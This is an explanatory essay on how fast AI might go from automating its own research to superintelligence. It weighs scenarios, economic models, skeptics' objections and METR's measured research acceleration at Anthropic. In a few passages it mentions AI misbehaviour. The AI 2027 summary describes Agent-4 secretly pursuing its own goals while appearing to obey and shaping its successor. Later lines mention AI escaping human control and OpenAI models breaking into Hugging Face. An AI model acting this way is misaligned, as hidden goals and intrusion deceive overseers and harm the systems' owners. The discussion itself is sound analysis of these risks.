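*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, shows how the feedback loop might look from inside a company. A fictional American developer, OpenBrain, uses each of its models to help build the next. The scenario measures the resulting speedup with a *research multiplier*. A multiplier of 3 means that the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in three weeks without AI help, including time spent waiting for experiments. The multiplier excludes gains from buying more chips.

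| Model and date in the scenario | What it can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-1, early 2026 | Solves well-defined programming problems quickly, but handles long tasks badly | 1.5 |
| Agent-1, after improvements | Works like a scatterbrained employee who needs careful management | 2 |
| Agent-2, early 2027 | Almost matches the best engineers, but chooses experiments less well than most of OpenBrain's scientists | 3 |
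| Agent-3, by mid-2027 | Helps to automate most of the company's research | About 10 |

The next model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any person. It secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to obey, and tries to shape its successor, Agent-5, to serve those goals. By the end of 2027, AI surpasses people at every task.

The forecast published with the scenario allowed about eight months from the superhuman coder to an AI far better than people at AI research, and another five to superintelligence in every field. Davidson and Houlden calculate that this means ten years of progress in thirteen months, and their own model gives about a 20% chance of something faster. The forecasters used a different method. They estimated how long people would take to reach each stage unaided, then divided by a multiplier. One estimate put the multiplier at 5 for the superhuman coder and 417 for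 the superhuman researcher. Much of the scenario's speed therefore comes from the later stages, for which there was no direct evidence.

A multiplier also doesn't measure how far progress can go. The scenario's notes give the example of a field where human researchers would reach the limits in five to ten years. With a multiplier of 100, AI would reach them in eighteen to thirty-seven days, and progress would then stop.

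The scenario's writers thought the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower than described. At five times slower, those events would take five years, which is too long to count as a fast takeoff. The scenario shows how the steps could fit together, but it isn't separate evidence that they will.

### Google DeepMind's four routes

An AI that does its own research is only one way to get from AGI to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe four, and think that several could happen at once and speed one another up:

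- *Scaling:* companies build larger models with more chips and data, or run many more copies.
- *New paradigms:* researchers find a fundamentally different method of building AI.
- *Collectives:* large numbers of AI agents cooperate so well that the group is superintelligent even if no member is.
- *Recursive improvement:* AI speeds up AI research, and the resulting AI speeds it up further.

Scaling is the easiest route to forecast because it has a track record. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on chips by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. Together these multiply effective computing power by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10. At that rate, a company that could run a million human-level AIs when AGI arrived could run a billion three years later. It would be hard to deny that a billion tireless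 experts were collectively superintelligent, provided they could work together. But three years is longer than most people mean by a fast takeoff, so scaling would have to combine with another route to produce one.

A new paradigm could cause a sudden jump, but new paradigms are inherently unpredictable. Collectives of AI agents might also arrive quickly, because agents can exchange information much faster than people can. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee at once and do without layers of managers. It is unclear whether a million copies of one model would achieve much more than a thousand, since human organisations benefit from having people who know different things.

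Recursive improvement is the route most likely to produce an explosion, and Genewein and colleagues compare it to three kinds of human evolution. AI can rewrite the programs and designs of its successors, much as genes change. It can also produce proofs, software and training data that later models learn from, much as people learn from books. The game-playing program AlphaZero improved this way, repeatedly learning from its own games while its design stayed the same. Groups of AI agents can also specialise and use the resources this saves to support more specialists. Most models of *r* treat all three as one category, "software", so they can't show which kind would drive an explosion or which would stop producing gains first.

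DeepMind's researchers say that recursive improvement could explode, fizzle out or do anything in between, and that there is no historical precedent for calibrating a forecast. They don't predict a fast takeoff, but Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, describes the subject as moving "from philosophical speculation to empirical research and governance questions".

### What has to be true

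For software alone to produce superintelligence within about a year of full research automation, all of the following have to hold:

1. *AI can do all of AI research.* If people still have to do 5% of the work, they can put twenty times as much effort into that part, but the research can't run far ahead of them.
2. *AI researchers are cheap to run.* Existing chips have to support a workforce that gets much more done than the human one.
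3. *Experiments and training keep pace.* AI researchers must learn enough from a fixed stock of chips, and must be able to train each new model faster as progress speeds up.
4. *Returns to research stay high enough.* Each improvement mustn't make the next one so much harder that progress slows too soon.
5. *The limits of software are far away.* Otherwise even a very rapid advance stops short of superintelligence.
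6. *The gains extend beyond AI research.* An AI that is superb at designing AI must also become, or quickly build, one that greatly exceeds people in nearly every other field.
7. *Nobody stops it.* Companies and governments have to let the process continue.

The fourth condition is weaker than *r* being above 1, which an intelligence explosion requires because each improvement has to come sooner than the last. A fast takeoff may not require it. Davidson and Houlden assume that software's usefulness for research has recently been doubling every three months, so if progress became eight times faster, it would double every eleven days. If *r* were exactly 1, that pace would hold, and a year would bring about four years of overall AI progress. If *r* were 0.7, the pace would gradually slow, but a year would still bring about two years of progress. Showing that *r* is a little below 1 would therefore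 rule out an intelligence explosion, but not a year of very fast progress.

Even so, the list is demanding. If each of the seven conditions had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all would hold would be only about 21%. The conditions aren't independent, which raises the figure. AI good enough to meet the first, for example, would probably also find ways to run better experiments. More chips or a new paradigm could also make up for weak returns to software research. But someone can find every step of the argument plausible and still think a fast takeoff is unlikely.

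## What is the case against a fast takeoff?

Someone who doubts a fast takeoff has to reject only one step in the argument for it. The oldest objection is that although AI will improve AI, this process won't start suddenly or in one place.

### Hanson and Christiano on gradual improvement

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about takeoff on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and again at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky thought that one small project might build a machine that improved itself too quickly for the rest of the world to catch up. Hanson thought that useful abilities come from many small pieces of knowledge, which thousands of organisations discover, sell and copy. A team with a slightly better design would still need most of those pieces, so it would do better to trade with everyone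 else than to try to get ahead of them.

Hanson still expected drastic change. By his estimates, the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, every thousand years or so once they farmed, and every fifteen years in the industrial age. Another jump of similar size would make it double every few weeks or months. Yudkowsky replied that human brains had stayed much the same through those changes, so the record is little guide to what happens when the minds doing the inventing also improve.

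Part of Hanson's case now looks wrong. He expected the first human-level machines to be scanned human brains running on computers, but Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* observes that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain scanning. His doubt that one project would pull far ahead looks more plausible. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that rivals, especially states, can match the most advanced capabilities within months. That is reassuring if takeoff lasts ten years, but a lead of a few months could be decisive if it lasts only six months.

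The best-known modern case for a gradual takeoff is Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would also have almost as large an effect. By the time the extremely powerful AI arrived, its predecessors would therefore already have changed the world and been speeding up AI research for some time, though less strongly.

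Nuclear weapons are the main historical exception, since a bomb with slightly too little uranium hardly explodes. Believers in a sudden takeoff also point to human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains fairly similar to ours but almost no technology, so a small improvement at the right point might matter enormously. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas companies work hard to make every version of an AI useful.

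Christiano proposed an economic test, which AI Impacts quotes. Takeoff is "slow" if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, while world output has recently grown about 3% a year. CeSIA's textbook on AI safety quotes him comparing a slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution, but "10x-100x faster".

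Even a takeoff that passes this test could feel sudden. The discussion in *A slow takeoff might still look fast* imagines AI that can replace human workers perfectly and whose output triples every year. Suppose human output also grows by 3% a year:

| Year | World output | Growth over the previous year | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | | 1% |
| 1 | 95 | 6% | 4% |
| 2 | 105 | 11% | 11% |
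| 3 | 130 | 24% | 26% |
| 4 | 200 | 53% | 50% |
| 5 | 403 | 102% | 74% |

This takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition because output more than doubles between years 0 and 4, before it doubles in year 5 alone. But someone watching the statistics in year 1 would have seen little more than a good year for the economy.

A takeoff that is "slow" in this sense can still go quickly from human-level AI to superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes Tom Davidson's 2023 forecast that AI would go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and would be significantly superhuman within another year. Christiano's argument is therefore a good reason to expect warning before human-level AI arrives, but a weak reason to expect much time between then and superintelligence.

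Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this in an online chat that began on 14 September 2021, summarised in *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*. Yudkowsky still expected an abrupt change. He also doubted that economic growth would give a warning, because regulations could keep even very capable AI out of most industries until it was too late to matter.

### Amdahl's law

Bottleneck arguments deny that AI can speed up every part of research. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl described how the slowest part of a job limits the whole. If a fraction *f* of the time is fixed and the rest goes *s* times faster, then:

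Overall speedup = 1 ÷ (*f* + (1 − *f*) ÷ *s*)

Take a research project that lasts 100 days, of which researchers spend ten waiting for a training run that nobody can shorten. AI speeds up the other ninety days:

| Speed of AI on the other 90 days | Length of the project | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 19 days | 5.3 |
| 100 times | 10.9 days | 9.2 |
| 1,000 times | 10.1 days | 9.9 |
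| Instant | 10 days | 10 |

If AI can't speed up a tenth of the work on a project, the project can never go more than ten times faster, however capable the AI becomes. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a conference keynote, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of software engineers' work before AI. The rest includes finding out what customers need, testing the product and taking responsibility for it. If AI did the coding instantly and the rest stayed the same, engineers would work only about one and a half times as fast.

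A tenfold limit would still allow a fast takeoff. Davidson and Houlden estimated that AI vastly better than people at everything is about ten years of ordinary progress beyond the full automation of AI research. A tenfold speedup would fit that progress into about one year. If a third of research time could not be sped up, the limit would be three years of progress per year, and superintelligence would take more than three years.

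Shares assumed to be fixed can also shrink. Researchers waiting for one long experiment may learn to get the same answer from several short ones, and AI may take over tasks that once required people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the second possibility by assuming that each 1% improvement in technology cuts the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. If μ is about 1, doubling the technology roughly halves the share. But the model by design leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments, which many skeptics consider the more serious bottleneck.

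### Can more researchers make up for too few chips?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If AI supplied a vast number of new researchers while the number of chips stayed fixed, those researchers might compensate by thinking harder and choosing better experiments, or they might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. When σ is above 1, chips and researchers are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarce one sets a limit. This invented example gives the two equal weight and keeps the chips fixed:

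| σ | Research effort with 10 times as many researchers | With 1,000 times as many | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times | Unlimited |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | Unlimited |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for an explosion driven by software alone. In their model, the rate at which algorithms improve is:

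Rate of improvement = θ × *A*^φ × *F*^λ

*A* is the quality of the algorithms and *F* is research effort, which combines chips and researchers. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and θ is a constant. As algorithms get better, proportional improvements get harder to find if φ is below 1 and easier if it is above 1.

When chips and researchers are substitutes, progress explodes if φ + λ is greater than 1. When they are complements (σ below 1), *F* soon reaches its limit, so an explosion requires φ alone to be greater than 1. But then a fixed staff of human researchers could also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. A σ below 1 would therefore come close to ruling out a software-only explosion, though progress could still accelerate until *F* reaches its limit.

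They estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When researchers' pay rises relative to the price of computing, a company that can substitute computing for researchers will buy more computing per employee. In the first version of their analysis, σ was 2.58, which means computing and researchers are strong substitutes.

The second version counted experiments instead of raw computing. As a company's largest model grows, a realistic test of a new idea needs more computing. Chips got cheaper, but models grew so quickly that each near-full-size experiment became more expensive relative to researchers' pay. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

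The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, and neither estimate is secure. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its computing between research and training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments, and they say the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. When they calculated the price of computing differently, the first estimate of σ fell from above 1 to 0.89, although the margin of error includes 1. They nevertheless describe their alternative results as qualitatively similar.

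Believers in a fast takeoff reply that researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this does not remove the limit, because it multiplies the number of tests only once. To keep escaping the limit, AI researchers would have to keep learning to extrapolate from ever smaller tests. More efficient algorithms don't help either, since they improve the small experiments and the full-size model in the same proportion.

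METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled by November 2026, but a doubling is small enough to occur under either version.

### Ideas get harder to find

Another objection is that the returns to research won't stay high enough for a fast takeoff. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips on schedule took more than eighteen times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s, presumably because earlier researchers had already found the easier ideas.

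The figure is weaker evidence against an explosion than it sounds. Chip density doubled about twenty times over that period, so each doubling took only about 15% more research than the one before. In the software models described earlier, progress speeds up if each doubling of AI's efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the last, and a 15% increase is well below that limit. Chips are a different technology, and a denser chip does not design the next one, but the example illustrates that ideas getting harder to find would stop an explosion only if the difficulty grew faster than the research workforce.

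The philosopher David Thorstad places the burden of proof on those who predict a fast takeoff. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis*, many of Bostrom's examples of rapid improvement plausibly describe how an explosion might look but give no evidence that it will happen. Others restate the conclusion, such as the suggestion that people may be one insight away from an explosion. This was a fair criticism of the argument in 2014. Newer versions, such as Davidson and Houlden's, use measurements but still depend heavily on judgement.

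Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher, makes a similar objection to the newer versions. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), a podcast from 27 November, he doubts there is enough evidence to be confident that the feedback loop would continue through many factors of ten before fizzling out.

### Chollet and the environment

François Chollet, who created the widely used AI software Keras, argued against an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. According to the summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, other people and a culture. In this view, most human intelligence is in our civilisation, and our environment, not our brain, currently limits what we can do. Chollet therefore denies that a much better brain would achieve much more on its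 own.

He also made what he called a purely empirical argument, which Mind Matters (2018) reproduces. Billions of people have lived and none has designed an intelligence greater than their own, so he concludes that a single human brain cannot do it.

That argument is weak. No single person could design and build an airliner from nothing either, but large groups do it routinely. A company could likewise run hundreds of thousands of copies of an AI researcher with access to most of what people have written. The fact that billions of people haven't done something also doesn't show that it is impossible, since nobody had built a working aeroplane before 1903.

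Yudkowsky answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He has long argued that brains matter more than Chollet allows, because the brain that evolved for life on the savanna also proved capable of space travel. A chimpanzee raised in a human home does not learn algebra, even though its surroundings are much like a child's.

Chollet's point about the environment is harder to dismiss. Even a brilliant AI needs instruments, data and experiments, and may have to wait for them. But this is another bottleneck argument, and bottlenecks can slow an intelligence explosion without making it impossible.

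### From AI research to everything else

Narayanan also questions whether AI that improves itself would become better than people at everything. In the July 2026 keynote, he separates four things that people often treat as one: AI that builds its own successor, AI with humanlike abilities, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He says none of them implies any of the others.

AI learns best when a computer can check the answer. Nobody has a good test of creativity, so AI could make its successors faster and cheaper without making them more creative. Narayanan adds that some tasks, such as forecasting the exact weather a year ahead, have limits that no intelligence can overcome. He suspects that people are already close to the limit on a surprising number of other tasks.

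In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies that AI research has plenty of checkable goals that reflect general ability, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Improvements in learning methods also tend to spread. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, was invented for translation and is now also used to generate pictures. Patel accepts that current models are worse than people at most things, but expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

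Critics told Patel that choosing a good measure is most of the work. The researcher Cindy Wu objected that people first have to turn vague aims into goals a model can't meet through loopholes, which requires costly data and test environments. Patel answers that ML researchers can do much of that work without expertise in other subjects. A study he paid for compared data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in basic training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and AI-generated text. This is useful evidence about basic training, but the study doesn't cover the later stages, in which companies train models to do particular jobs.

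Mathematical progress in late 2026 also challenges Narayanan's position. In July, he said that language models seemed nowhere near the great moments of human invention, except possibly in narrow areas. By November, as Williams recounts, AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Narayanan could answer that he expects AI to do well in subjects like mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. But finding the proof still required invention, which makes it harder to treat creativity as a distant barrier.

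### AI as normal technology

Even if AI capabilities grow quickly, people may take decades to make use of them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also call "normal" although both changed the world. They use the phrase "normal technology" to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it.

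Their framework has four stages:

1. Researchers improve AI models.
2. Companies turn the models into products.
3. Early users learn what the products are good for.
4. Organisations, laws and professions adapt.

The last stage is the slowest. When factories first got electricity, their owners replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came about forty years later, once owners had realised that electricity could power each machine separately, rearranged their buildings around the assembly line and trained workers differently. Narayanan says the equivalent stage for AI has hardly begun, even in software engineering.

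Reliability is one reason for the delay. Narayanan's group tested models that three leading companies released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose dramatically while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that completes the same 70% of tasks every time is much more useful than one that fails unpredictably 30% of the time, because an employer can give the first agent only the tasks it can complete.

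People can also be slow to use what they already have. O'Reilly reports that in 2025 Narayanan cited Sam Altman's figures showing that fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of paying users had been using ChatGPT's reasoning models each day. But according to the same announcement by Altman, those shares rose to 7% and 24% within days of GPT-5 beginning to choose the reasoning model for people automatically. A better product removed part of the delay without any change in laws or organisations.

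Experiments in the physical world also take time. Narayanan gives the example of medicine, where clinical trials can require thousands of patients and last 10 to 15 years. Even if an AI designed the right drug in an afternoon, doctors would still have to wait five years to learn whether patients survived that long.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is more optimistic about working around physical limits. It suggests a formula in which research effort is thinking to the power of 0.7 multiplied by physical work and equipment to the power of 0.3, because about 70% of research and development spending goes on labour. With physical work and equipment fixed, a thousand times as much thinking would give about 126 times as much research effort, before allowing for duplication. The formula assumes that thinking can always replace some physical work. The clinical trial looks more like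 the case described by Amdahl's law, in which part of the work can't be replaced.

### Slow capabilities or slow effects?

Clinical trials and slow adoption limit how fast superintelligence could change the world, but they do not show that it will be slow to arrive. A machine that designed the right drug in an afternoon would be far more capable than any human chemist, even while the drug was still in trials.

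Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophe now expect AGI soon but think it will transform the world very slowly. She suggests measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology. Suppose that in 2028 AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. The speed of takeoff would be the number of years of progress, at the old pace, that those fields made each year. Someone who expects two years and someone who expects fifty disagree about takeoff, even if they agree about AGI.

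Adoption is probably the right measure for jobs and economic growth, but it is less suitable for dangers that do not depend on it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in their May 2026 post that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adapt before causing harm. Their separate answer to misuse is that societies should strengthen their defences. An AI that escaped human control would not have to wait either. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so without anyone at Hugging Face adopting them.

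oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay has significant flaws and is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and considers work on governance and alignment urgent. Narayanan also wants new policies, but objects to relying on alignment. He says that people can choose not to let AI systems own and run companies, and that a world which allowed this would already be a catastrophe, whatever the systems wanted. That is an argument about what people should do, and it does not establish that they will.

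### How the skeptics responded to 2026

Narayanan still makes the argument about adoption but has qualified it. According to O'Reilly, he and Kapoor did not think in 2025 that self-improving AI would be an exception to the normal pattern. In July 2026 Narayanan said that the framework held "unless and until" there was some discontinuity, such as self-improving AI. He said he took that possibility seriously but was not very worried about it, because nothing a company did in its laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

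Christiano has moved further towards expecting a fast takeoff soon. He gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, which would leave no time for world output to double over four years first. If such a machine then doubled output within a year, takeoff would be fast by his 2018 definition. According to Astral Codex Ten, he already gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance when he was its leading opponent, so this isn't quite a reversal. Weaker AI systems did come first, as he had predicted, but their economic effects have been smaller than he expected. Kapoor and Narayanan noted in May that American growth was about average and unemployment was below 5%.

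Erdil still thinks a software-only explosion is unlikely, but he no longer treats it as remote. In April 2025 he appeared on an episode of Patel's podcast titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. In November 2026 his median date for full automation was 2040, and he gave a software-only explosion a 10% to 20% chance of happening within three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who was debating him, put the chance above 50%. They agreed that either probability was high enough that the world needed a plan.

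Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the skeptics, thinks their best arguments concern speed and scale rather than direction. He starts from the principle that extraordinary events are rare, but admits that this kind of caution has a poor recent record on AI. In 2022, a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025.

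## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Believers in a fast takeoff and their critics both make predictions about the years before AI can do research on its own. If the critics are right about bottlenecks, even excellent AI assistants should do little for a company's overall pace, because researchers will still have to wait for chips and experiments. If the feedback loop is as strong as believers think, the pace should already be rising, and should rise again with each better model. (Christiano's gradual view also predicts an early speedup, so finding one doesn't by itself show that takeoff will be fast.)

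### Code, productivity and pace

Companies and journalists quote three quantities, often as though they were interchangeable:

- *Share of code:* how much of a company's program code AI writes.
- *Researcher productivity:* how much more useful work a researcher does with AI than without it.
- *Pace of progress:* how much faster the company's models improve.

AI can write most of a company's code while speeding up its research only slightly. Suppose a new training method takes 100 days to develop, with 20 days of coding, 20 of thinking and discussion, and 60 of waiting for experiments. If AI starts writing 90% of the code and coding time falls to 5 days, the researchers do 40 days of work in 25, making them 1.6 times as productive. But the method still takes 85 days to develop, so the company develops methods only 18% faster. If half of the models' improvement comes from better methods and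 the rest from extra chips, the models improve only 9% faster.

Many of Anthropic's published figures are about code. According to Tom's Hardware, the company said its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged, and an October 2026 securities filing put the share at more than 90% for September. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

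Kwa, a METR researcher, estimated what the eightfold increase in code implied for the pace of research (2026). Under a standard economic formula, if researchers used to spend half their time coding, their total useful output is multiplied by the square root of the increase in code, or about 2.8. Kwa then applied a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which gives researchers' work a weight of 0.55 and computing 0.45, and got a research pace about 1.8 times the old one.

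The 2.8-fold increase in productivity hardly depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers would have shifted their time away from coding, so they would have had to code over twenty times as fast to write eight times as much. If it is a good substitute, they would spend most of their time coding and would need to be only about five times as fast. Productivity rises by between 2.75 and 2.9 times in both cases.

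The weaker assumption is that a line of code is still worth as much as it used to be. AI tends to write longer programs for the same job, and people now ask it for programs they wouldn't have bothered to write themselves. Kwa calculated that if AI code is 1.8 times as wordy, the productivity gain falls to about 2x. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the whole approach, and the October filing gives them some support. In that filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter is over 45 times the 2024 level. The same formulas would convert that into research running almost three times as fast, which is well above METR's central estimate for roughly the same months.

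### The trial that found a slowdown

The best-known measurement of AI's effect on productivity found that programmers took about 20% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR ran the trial between February and June 2025 with sixteen experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers nevertheless believed that AI had sped them up by about 20%.

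METR started a larger trial that August with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR came to distrust the results. Many developers now refused to take part because they didn't want to do any tasks without AI. Those who relied on AI most were probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would understate its benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who was willing to join. The recorded times were also unreliable for developers who ran several AI agents at once.

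By February 2026, METR (2026) thought that newer models did speed developers up. It had to rely more on developers' own estimates, even though the trial had cast doubt on them. In a survey METR published that May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and their speed by 3. METR (2026) had expected speed to rise more than value, since people do some extra tasks only because AI makes them easy.

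Respondents also estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, during the trial that found a slowdown. The trial's participants were different people with different jobs, so both results could be true. But the contrast is a good reason to adjust the respondents' estimate of 2 for March 2026 downward.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

None of this measures how fast a company's models improve. METR tried to measure this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), published on 5 November. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. *Twice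 as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that they did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models themselves.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A task is well specified if a program or a language model can grade the result. The main public evidence is an index that combines many tests into one score. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's models had climbed it before and after October 2025:

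| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, using redacted evidence too | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of which models to compare. The wider range comes from different assumptions about how difficulty varies across the test questions. If the questions a model still fails are far harder than those it passes, a few extra correct answers represent a lot of progress. METR said that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the index alone can't rule out an acceleration of only 10%.

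Scores for unreleased models made a lasting change in the pace of progress more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, at the Mythos model, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 times, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9 times. The result surprised informed people such as Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

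METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed.

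### How much does Claude do by itself?

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, calls the change over twelve months "nothing short of a paradigm shift".

METR was more restrained. It understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". The two accounts are compatible if Claude leads many routine projects and few important ones. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work, so a newer model that rated AI's contribution to the same work more highly could raise the percentage.

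The improvement is easier to see on narrower tests. Tom's Hardware describes a test in which each new Claude model tries to make training code run faster. A model released in May 2025 made the code run about three times as fast, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. This kind of task suits AI because success can be measured by timing the code, while there is no equivalent test for deciding which model to train next.

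### Redactions and payment

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material covered intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions, but the public cannot check much of METR's reasoning.

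Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That worry is reasonable if the aim is to slow the race, but it is also convenient for a company about to sell shares. Mowshowitz thinks the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published index. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so releasing it might not settle the matter.

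Anthropic did not pay METR, which is funded by donations, but did give it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable. METR still depends on companies for access, and noted that criticising redactions could reduce that access in future. This gives METR a reason to be gentle with Anthropic, but less reason to exaggerate the acceleration.

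### A threshold of two

Whether the true figure is 1.8 or 2.2 has practical importance because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress". According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when it sees or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with the automation of research as a plausible cause.

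The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. Benzinga (2026) noted that the company had become less confident of this because its tests were getting too easy to measure further improvement. Brinsa reports that the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate of just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

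METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) on the same day as the main assessment. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the warning threshold. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

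This was METR's second complaint of the year. METR (2026) had agreed with Anthropic's February risk report that the risk was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research well before fully automating it.

By late October, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it had already done so. Because the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, no available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the decision is largely up to the company. METR's comparison period also differs slightly from the policy's. If Anthropic had once sustained a faster pace than its average for March 2024 to October 2025, the ratio as the policy defines it would be lower than METR's.

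### Cotra's extrapolation

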